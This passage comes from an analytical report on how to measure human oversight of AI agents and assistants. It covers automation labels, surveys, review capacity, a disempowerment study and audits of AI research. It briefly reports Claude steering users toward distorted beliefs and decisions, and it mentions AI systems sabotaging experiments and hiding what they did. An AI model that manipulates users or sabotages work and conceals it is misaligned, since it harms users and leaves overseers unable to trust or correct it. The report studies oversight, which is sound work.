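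For agents that businesses build through the API, Anthropic could only examine single tool calls, such as one command or one search. Claude judged that a human was involved in 73% of the sampled calls overall, with 87% for the simplest tasks and 67% for highly complex ones. Anthropic treats its estimates of human involvement as upper limits because, in manual checks, Claude sometimes identified a human where there was none but was nearly always right when it found none. At least a quarter of the calls therefore seem to have had no visible human involvement, although someone may have reviewed the results later in a system that Anthropic can't see. Even in the other calls, the human may have done no more than type the original request.

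Anthropic concludes from this that regulators shouldn't require people to approve every action, and should focus on whether people can monitor agents and intervene. The evidence supports not requiring approvals fairly well, because approving can become a habit. But the case for focusing on monitoring needs evidence that monitoring catches mistakes, which counts of interruptions can't provide.

### What people report about their own checking

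Surveys can cover what people do outside the chat window, which logs can't record. In *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) asked 319 knowledge workers for examples of using generative AI at work. They collected 936 examples and asked, for each one, whether the person had thought critically and how much effort it took.

People who were more confident in the AI reported less critical thinking, and people who were more confident in their own ability to do the task reported more. Respondents described checking answers against outside sources and their own expertise, especially when accuracy mattered. They gave time pressure, the limits of their job and unfamiliarity with a subject as reasons for not checking. Some relied on the AI without checking its answers in routine or low-stakes tasks.

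This suggests that people's confidence affects how much they check, but it doesn't show that they check too little. Someone who has seen a model format a hundred reference lists correctly has good reason to be confident and only glance at the next one. The problem is overreliance, which means accepting wrong output, and researchers can't measure that with a survey unless they know which outputs were wrong. The effect might also run the other way, with people staying confident because they rarely check and so find few mistakes.

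Lee and colleagues' measure of critical thinking also includes more than review, such as setting clear goals and refining prompts, so the fundraiser who spent ten turns on tone could honestly report a lot of critical thinking. Before asking the questions, the researchers gave respondents examples of critical thinking, such as checking the tone of an email or the accuracy of some code. The examples made the term clearer, but they may also have led people to remember more checking than they had done.

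Lee and colleagues also point out that a person who uses AI output without editing it may have reviewed it carefully and decided it needed no changes. This is another reason to doubt Handa and colleagues' suggestion that edits outside the chat would reveal the missing human involvement. Even a complete record of edits would miss these people, and it would include people who changed only the formatting, such as the font.

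In the University of Melbourne and KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025), a survey of over 48,000 people in 47 countries, 66% of employees reported relying on AI output without evaluating it. This is the most direct survey figure on the question, but it counts people rather than outputs, so it doesn't measure how much of their AI-assisted work went unchecked. The 66% can include both people who occasionally skip checking an email and people who never check anything.

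The same survey found that 53% of employees were willing to trust AI at work, either by relying on its output or by giving it data. Trust was higher among people who used AI more often (correlation 0.46). Combined with Lee and colleagues' result, this suggests that the heaviest users may check the smallest share of what they get. But the two results come from different samples, and trust in AI generally may differ from confidence in it for a particular task. The survey's fieldwork ended in January 2025, before agents came into wide use, so most respondents were probably thinking of chatbots whose answers they could read in a minute or two.

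Anthropic's 2026 survey of its users would be a natural place to ask what they did to check the last output they relied on. Anthropic can link answers to sessions, so it could then compare the checking reported for conversations labelled automation with that reported for conversations labelled augmentation. People may exaggerate how much they check, but the comparison would still be useful if they exaggerate about equally under both labels.

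In an internal survey, most of Anthropic's employees thought they could "fully delegate" only 0% to 20% of their work. This suggests many would still check the results of requests that a classifier would label Directive. However, they were describing the models of 2025, and they know more than most people about how such models fail. Anthropic also found that some of its staff feared losing the deeper skills needed to write and critique code. If they are right, people could review as often as before but catch fewer mistakes.

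### Watching people work

Observing users directly avoids both the gaps in the logs and people's tendency to overstate their diligence in self-reports. Screen recordings like Shen and Tamkin's could show whether a person runs the tests or scrolls through a file before accepting it. But theirs came from a short exercise with a small program, and participants knew that researchers were studying them. People may read far less in everyday work when an agent has changed forty files.

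Records of what developers accept are easier to collect. Anthropic cites a 2025 study in which Sarkar found that experienced developers are more likely to accept code written by agents. They may read less of the code, give better instructions and so get better code, or recognise good code faster. An acceptance rate, like an approval rate, can't separate these explanations.

Experiments in which the AI is sometimes wrong can measure whether people notice. Lee and colleagues describe one by Buçinca and colleagues, who tested "cognitive forcing functions", designs that slow the user down, for example by making people wait before they see the AI's answer. People accepted fewer wrong answers with these designs than when the AI only explained its recommendations. This matters for the labels because two users could have much the same exchange with a model but catch different numbers of mistakes,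 depending on what the software made them do first.

Such experiments are likely to overstate the share of mistakes people would catch from a tool that is right 99 times out of 100. Researchers need enough mistakes to count, so they usually have to include more than people would meet in ordinary work, and participants who keep finding mistakes may look harder for the next one. A company could get a more realistic figure by planting a few harmless faults in its own AI agents' work over several months, with its employees' general consent, and recording how many reach the final product.

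Another approach is to see what happens to the work afterwards. In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) studied the company's workforce. According to *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a Korean summary of the study, they compared 192 engineers who had adopted agents with 74 who hadn't. Engineers added much more code after adopting agents, and the company deleted or reversed agent-written code at about the same rate as human-written code.

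If nobody had reviewed the agents' code and much of it had been bad, more of it would probably have been undone. The result is therefore mildly reassuring about the code's quality. It is weaker evidence that people reviewed the code, because someone has to notice a fault before removing it, and bad code can survive if nobody reads it. The same figures could come from good agents with careless reviewers or from mediocre agents with careful ones. The researchers also acknowledge that engineers chose when to adopt agents, so those who did may have been better at supervising them.

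### How much people could read

Even people who want to review everything may not have the time. Wilmers and colleagues calculated that even Anthropic's non-technical staff would need half the work week to read everything their agents produce. *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (Hochstein, 2026) gives the figures by department, based on three quarters of a word per token and a reading speed of 250 words a minute.

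| Department | Hours to read one week's output | Share of a 40-hour week |
|---|---|---|
| Marketing and communications | 12 | 30% |
| Legal, policy and trust | 26 | 65% |
| Finance and accounting | 43 | 108% |
| Engineering and research | 424 | 1,060% |

The figure for engineers amounts to about 6.4 million words a week. Hochstein notes that a week has only 168 hours, so an engineer couldn't read them all even without sleeping. An engineer who read for 40 hours would get through about 9% of them.

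These figures don't show how much the employees read, and much of the output may not need reading. An agent's text can include plans, abandoned drafts and notes on its next steps, and a person can often judge the result by reading the final version or running a test. But careful checking is slower than reading. Nobody can trace a calculation back to its source or work out what a function does with unusual input at 250 words a minute. If engineers needed to read only a tenth of the output, at the speed of ordinary prose, that would still take them 42 hours a week. For marketing staff, a tenth would take a little over an hour, so they could feasibly review all the parts that matter.

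Anthropic is an extreme case. By August 2026 its interactive agents were running six hours for every hour an employee worked, and probably few other companies come close to that. Its staff also have unusually good access to the models and feel pressure to use them. The calculation is therefore less useful as an estimate for a typical office than as an indication of what happens as the number of agents grows.

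The limited time also affects how people review what they do look at. *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that agents spent 80% of the elapsed time in sessions waiting for a person. In one sense this is good for oversight, since the agents can't continue until someone answers. But every minute of careful reading leaves other agents idle, which gives people a reason to answer quickly. The agents also don't rank their requests well. One engineer, quoted by Hochstein, compared them to children who raise the same alarm over a juice box as over a cut finger. A person who can't tell which requests are serious may give them all the same brief look.

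The number of code changes per engineer has grown about fivefold since December 2025. If engineers spent as many hours on review as before, each change would get about a fifth of the review time it used to. They could spend longer on review, since they now write less code themselves, but reviewing changes of the same size as carefully as before would take about five times the hours.

Employees have responded partly by managing the agents instead of reading their work. The share of their interactive sessions classed as meta-work, such as building tools to monitor agents, rose from 10% to 22%. Some employees have one agent sort the requests from others or review another agent's work. This can be a sensible use of limited attention if the reviewing agent finds real faults and passes the serious ones to a person. It also makes the labels even harder to interpret. If an engineer tells one agent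 to review another's code and then leaves it to work, the session would count as Directive, and therefore as automation, because the engineer has handed over a complete task with minimal interaction. Yet the purpose of the session is oversight. Whether a person has reviewed anything then depends on whether the engineer reads the reviewing agent's report.

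## What the labels can say about people withdrawing from oversight

Transcripts mostly don't show whether people check the AI's work, but someone worried about human control might still use the automation share as a warning sign. For that to work, the share would have to reflect disengagement, meaning a fall over time in how much people review or direct the AI work they rely on. Anthropic drew a similar but hopeful inference in January 2026, when it read a rise in the augmentation share as a possible move towards "human-in-the-loop" interactions.

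The argument for using the automation share as a warning has three premises:

1. When people automate more, they are less involved in the work.
2. When people are less involved, they review less of the work.
3. When people review less across millions of interactions, human oversight gets weaker.

### Does automation mean less involvement?

The best support for this premise comes from cases where people delegate the same task in different ways. For example, people write blog posts both in Claude Code and in chat, and a person who typed a single prompt probably steered the draft less than one who went back and forth.

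However, people can be heavily involved in a conversation and still give up control. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) describes users who asked Claude for verdicts on their romantic partners over dozens or hundreds of exchanges. Claude called the partners manipulative or toxic and told users what to do, and some users ended relationships on that basis. Learning is probably the best fit among Anthropic's five categories, so these conversations would count as augmentation.

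Such extreme cases are rare. As a claim about averages for similar tasks, the premise is plausible if involvement means steering the output, but much weaker if it means making the decision.

### Does less involvement mean less review?

People who haven't followed the work may not know enough to check it. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, warn that AI researchers who stop doing hands-on work could lose the detailed knowledge they need to spot errors. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, quote the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam: "I myself barely look at raw code anymore".

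But delegation also frees time, which people could spend on review. Chan and colleagues make this point but add that researchers might instead use the time to advance AI capabilities. In Anthropic's fluency data, conversations that produced an artifact had more iteration but less visible checking, the opposite of what we would expect if people spent the freed time on review.

How much people review also depends on things the label doesn't record. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment by Mosier and colleagues, in which people who felt accountable for their decisions did more to verify them. An accountant who must sign a tax return may delegate the whole calculation and then check every line.

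### Does less review mean weaker oversight?

Bodkin and colleagues compared pull requests, which are proposed changes to software, in open-source AI projects from early 2024 with those from late 2025 to mid-2026. Among changes with no detected AI use, another person formally reviewed about 80% in both periods. But human comments per thousand lines of reviewed code fell by roughly half, whether or not AI use was detected. A record of whether someone had reviewed each change would not have shown most of this decline.

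Fewer comments per line could mean that reviewers paid less attention, that the code was cleaner, or that reviewers worked as hard as ever but had more code to review. The median regular contributor submitted 183% more code than in early 2024. If total code grew by the same proportion and comments per line halved, total comments rose by about 40%. This estimate is rough because the growth figure is a median for regular contributors, while the comment rate pools all eligible changes. Still, it suggests that the amount of code grew faster than reviewers' capacity to review it, rather than that they withdrew.

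Less review is also harmless if the work needs less of it. Chan and colleagues are mainly concerned with the "oversight gap", the difference between how much oversight the work needs and how much it gets. More reliable AI would lower the need for oversight, while faster work and higher stakes would raise it.

Suppose a team leaves 20% of its work unreviewed and 4% of all its work contains an error. If review catches every error, 0.8% of the work goes out with an error. If the team later leaves 40% unreviewed but the error rate has dropped to 1%, only 0.4% does, so fewer errors get out even though the team reviews less. Oversight could still have weakened in one important respect, because nobody would be checking that 40% if the error rate rose again.

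### How much unreviewed work the label can detect

A simple formula gives the share of interactions whose output nobody reviews, leaving aside conversations with no label:

U = A(1 − d) + (1 − A)(1 − a)

Here A is the automation share, d is the share of automated interactions whose output someone reviews, and a is the same share for augmented interactions. Rearranging gives:

U = (1 − a) + A(a − d)

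The automation share therefore affects how much work goes unreviewed only to the extent that automated and augmented work are reviewed at different rates. The table uses Anthropic's published automation shares, but the review rates are illustrative.

| Scenario | A | d | a | U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 automation share | 41% | 40% | 70% | 42.3% |
| August 2025 automation share | 49% | 40% | 70% | 44.7% |
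| November 2025 automation share | 45% | 40% | 70% | 43.5% |
| Same share as November, less review of automated work | 45% | 30% | 70% | 48.0% |
| Same share as November, less review of all work | 45% | 30% | 60% | 53.5% |

If the review rate is 30 percentage points lower for automated work than for augmented work, the rise in automation from 41% to 49% adds 2.4 points of unreviewed work, or 1.2 points if half the rise came from the change of classifier. When automation is at 45%, a 10-point fall in the review rate for automated work adds 4.5 points without changing any labels. Automation's share would have to rise by 15 points to add that much on its own.

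The label can miss the most worrying kind of disengagement, in which people delegate the same tasks as before but stop checking the results.

The automation share can also rise without people withdrawing from oversight. The second row assumes that conversations that switch to automation take on its lower review rate. Suppose instead that 8 in every 100 conversations switch because users have learned to put all their instructions in one message, and that these users check the output as carefully as before. The review rate for automated work then rises from 40% to about 45%, and unreviewed work stays at 42.3%. If people generally check delegated work more because they didn't see the model produce it, unreviewed work would fall as the automation share rose.

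### A recipe and a production change

A Directive request for a lentil soup recipe adds one conversation to the automation share, and so does a Directive request to change the live software that schedules a hospital's operations.

Suppose a sample contains 95 recipes and 5 such software changes, and a mistake in the software matters 100 times as much as a mistake in a recipe. The automation share is 100% whether people review all the software changes and no recipes, or all the recipes and no software changes. In the first case, 95% of the requests go unreviewed, but they account for only 16% of the total stakes (95 out of 595). In the second, 5% of the requests go unreviewed, but they account for 84% of the stakes.

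The factor of 100 is arbitrary, and people would disagree about the right one. Sorting tasks into a few bands by their stakes and reporting review separately for each band would be more transparent.

The bands would need to be fairly narrow. Benzinga's *Anthropic's Claude Study Reveals Surprising Shift in How Humans Work With AI* (2026) reports that more than half of about 250,000 conversations involved delegating consequential tasks. A category that broad can't single out the few actions that could do serious damage. More useful tests would be whether someone can undo an action and how many people it affects.

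### Measuring surrendered judgement

Sharma and colleagues tried to measure loss of control more directly. They call a person situationally disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements aren't authentically their own, or their actions go against their values. It is rarely clear from a transcript what someone values, so the researchers mainly rated the potential for each kind of harm, from none to severe.

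The sample was 1.5 million consumer Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025. Claude Haiku 4.5 screened out conversations with little relevance, and the more capable Opus 4.5 rated the remaining 110,233. The most common severe rating was for potential for distorted beliefs, at 0.076% of all conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, 5% of those on health, and under 1% of those on software.

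Delegation measures give a very different picture. Shao and colleagues' ratings make personal medical guidance look firmly under human control, even though Sharma and colleagues found that health was among the areas where people were most at risk of losing control.

They also looked for signs that the harm had happened. In 0.048% of conversations, users seemed to have adopted distorted beliefs, and in 0.018% they seemed to have acted against their values, for example by sending a message Claude had drafted and then regretting it. The true rates are probably higher, since people who regret following advice may never return to tell the model.

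In a small human check, one person rated 50 conversations on seven scales, giving 350 ratings. Opus 4.5 matched 74% of them exactly and came within one level on 96%. The 96% figure is less impressive than it looks, because on a four-level scale a classifier that always answered "mild" would be within one level of every rating except "severe". With only one human rater, the check also didn't measure how often people agree with each other.

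The sample included many conversations chosen because they seemed severe. This helps test the classifier on serious cases but can't show how often the method raises false alarms in ordinary use. If it wrongly marked one conversation in 2,000 as severe, those errors would account for about two thirds of the 0.076% marked severe. The differences between subjects are therefore more trustworthy than the exact rates.

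The measure also leaves out most oversight of work. The screening removes purely technical conversations, and the scale for delegated actions puts help with technical tasks at its lowest level. The measure would probably miss a programmer who releases code without reading it.

To track changes over time, Sharma and colleagues rated over 500,000 conversations on which users had given feedback between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential became more common, especially after May 2025. But the mix of users giving feedback may have changed. Better models may also have drawn fewer complaints about simple failures, which would make these conversations a larger share of the sample. Users gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average, so user satisfaction is poor evidence that users stayed in control.

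### Who leads AI research

Anthropic also estimated in September 2026 that Claude had led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic's own models rated the work on an automation scale from the research group Epoch AI. Bodkin and colleagues report that the AI "leads" when it completes most of a task from a high-level request while a "human supervises, course-corrects, and approves outputs". Over 90% of the work was rated "AI collaborates" or higher.

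This measures delegation better than the automation share in one respect, because it rates R&D work rather than conversations of every kind. The rise is also much larger than the four points that a change of classifier added to the chat figures, so it probably reflects a real change. The threshold may account for part of the rise, since a small improvement can move many tasks from just below "leads" to just above it.

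However, the definition includes human supervision without measuring how good it is. A researcher who studies every result and one who approves everything at a glance could both supervise work that Claude "leads". The rise to 26% therefore shows that Anthropic's staff have more AI-led work to supervise, but not whether they are supervising it less well.

### Proposals for measuring oversight directly

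Chan and colleagues propose 14 measures of automated AI R&D. The table shows the five most directly related to whether people still oversee the work.

| Measure | How a company would collect it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent reviewing | Software sorts researchers' screen activity into categories | Time isn't the same as care, and tracking raises privacy concerns |
| AI's role in high-stakes decisions | Staff answer a survey at each major approval, such as the start of a training run | Staff may understate the AI's role |
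| Defects by level of review | The company records who reviewed each sampled output and what faults appeared later | Some faults never come to light |
| Attempts to subvert research | The company logs incidents such as sabotaged experiments | An AI may hide what it did |
| Permission lists | Teams list what AI systems may do with and without approval | The rules may differ from what happens in practice |

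Chan and colleagues consider time tracking, the survey and permission lists the easiest to start with. Tracking defects would take the most effort, but it comes closest to measuring the unreviewed share in the formula and also tests whether review works. The results would need careful interpretation because people tend to review risky work most, so reviewed work could contain more faults than unreviewed work even if the review was excellent. A company could avoid this problem by randomly choosing which of several similar, fairly low-risk outputs receive a full review.

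Bodkin and colleagues argue that AI companies publish no measure that tests whether staff understand what the AI has built. Even the rate at which people intervene doesn't test this, because a person can keep sending work back when it fails without knowing why it failed. They propose comprehension audits, in which independent experts choose a piece of research and ask the people responsible to explain it without help from AI. A failed audit would pause any release that depends on the work.

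If 10% of projects would fail an audit, 22 random audits would have a 90% chance of finding at least one failure. That is enough to detect a problem but too few to track a trend, because two failures in 22 audits would be consistent with a true failure rate from about 3% to 28%.

No lab has yet tried these audits. Staff might also study for them, although short notice would limit this. Even so, the audits would test whether staff understand the files they approve, while a review log only records that they opened and approved them.

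### What a usable indicator would combine

A usable indicator of withdrawal from oversight would combine measures of delegation, review, the ability to intervene and stakes, and would use a fixed classifier. Transcripts can provide most of the evidence on delegation and stakes. Measuring review and the ability to intervene requires other evidence, such as permission settings, approval records and answers from users.

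Suppose a company's AI agents complete 1,000 high-stakes tasks in each of two quarters.

| High-stakes tasks | First quarter | Second quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Delegated with a single instruction | 600 | 600 |
| Reviewed before use | 800 | 650 |
| Not reviewed, but someone could still stop or undo the result | 170 | 250 |
| Not reviewed, and nobody could stop or undo the result | 30 | 100 |

The automation share is 60% in both quarters, but the number of tasks that nobody reviewed and nobody could reverse more than triples. That last row is the most important to track, because even a few such tasks could do serious harm.

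The company should publish the rows separately, because a single combined score could hide a drop in review of dangerous tasks behind a rise in review of easy ones.

The hardest part is measuring how people review the AI's work. One method is to ask them, soon after a task, what they did to check the result. With 2,000 random answers in each round, the margin of error on a change between rounds would be about 3 percentage points. A sample of that size seems feasible, because Anthropic's 2026 survey was much larger. People will probably overstate their checking, so the company should compare some answers with automatic records, such as whether the person opened the file or ran the tests. Approval and interruption counts could help, though neither measures how closely anyone checked the work.

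The classifier would matter less here than it does for the automation share, because it wouldn't be used to determine whether anyone had reviewed the work. It would still need to stay fixed, because it would sort tasks by stakes. A new version that moved routine tasks into the high-stakes band could make review look better or worse without any change in behaviour. The AI autonomy rating could supplement the delegation measure, since it captures how many decisions people leave to the model.

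### Who could collect it

An AI company has records of the sessions, but often can't see what happens to the output. An employer can see which contract went to a client or which code went live, and who approved it, but may not have the whole session. Measuring review of important work will therefore usually require data from both.

Outside researchers can help choose the questions. In the 2026 pilot with Stanford, Oxford and METR, Anthropic says its contractual rights let it review the studies only on certain matters, including user privacy. Its legal and privacy teams still had to approve each study's final set-up. Anthropic also left out data from Team, Enterprise and API customers. This protected business customers, but it excluded much of the use in which an unreviewed action could affect many people.

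Privacy rules also make it harder to follow the same people over time, which is the most direct way to detect disengagement. Sharma and colleagues could analyse only single transcripts, and they used feedback data for their trend because Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time. A panel of users who agreed to be followed for a year would be smaller and less typical, but it could show whether individuals were checking less.

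Chan and colleagues suggest confidential reporting to governments on AI companies' own research, possibly as industry-wide totals. Totals protect trade secrets but can hide the worst case. If four labs review 90% of their high-stakes work and a fifth reviews 40%, the simple average is still 80%. Regulators would need each lab's figure, even if the public saw only the average.

A company also has a conflict of interest when its model grades how people use that same model. The company chooses the question, the classifier and which results to publish. It could benefit from errors in either direction, since a high augmentation share reassures people worried about control, while a high share of AI-led research may impress investors. The grading can be unreliable even if the company acts in good faith, because if Claude misses a mistake while doing a task, it may well miss it again when judging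 whether the user should have caught it.

A relatively cheap way to test this would be to have another company's model and blinded human raters label the same sample. Sharma and colleagues have published their prompts, so other companies could at least apply the same questions to their own data.

Outsiders also need enough access to challenge the company's conclusions. For example, Anthropic argued in February 2026 that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating R&D was very low. METR saw some non-public material and concluded in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's report didn't adequately support this claim. But METR relied on Anthropic to share that material. Bodkin and colleagues warn that auditors who depend on a lab for money or access may hesitate to report bad news, and they regard mandatory audits by someone the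 lab doesn't choose as a strong safeguard.
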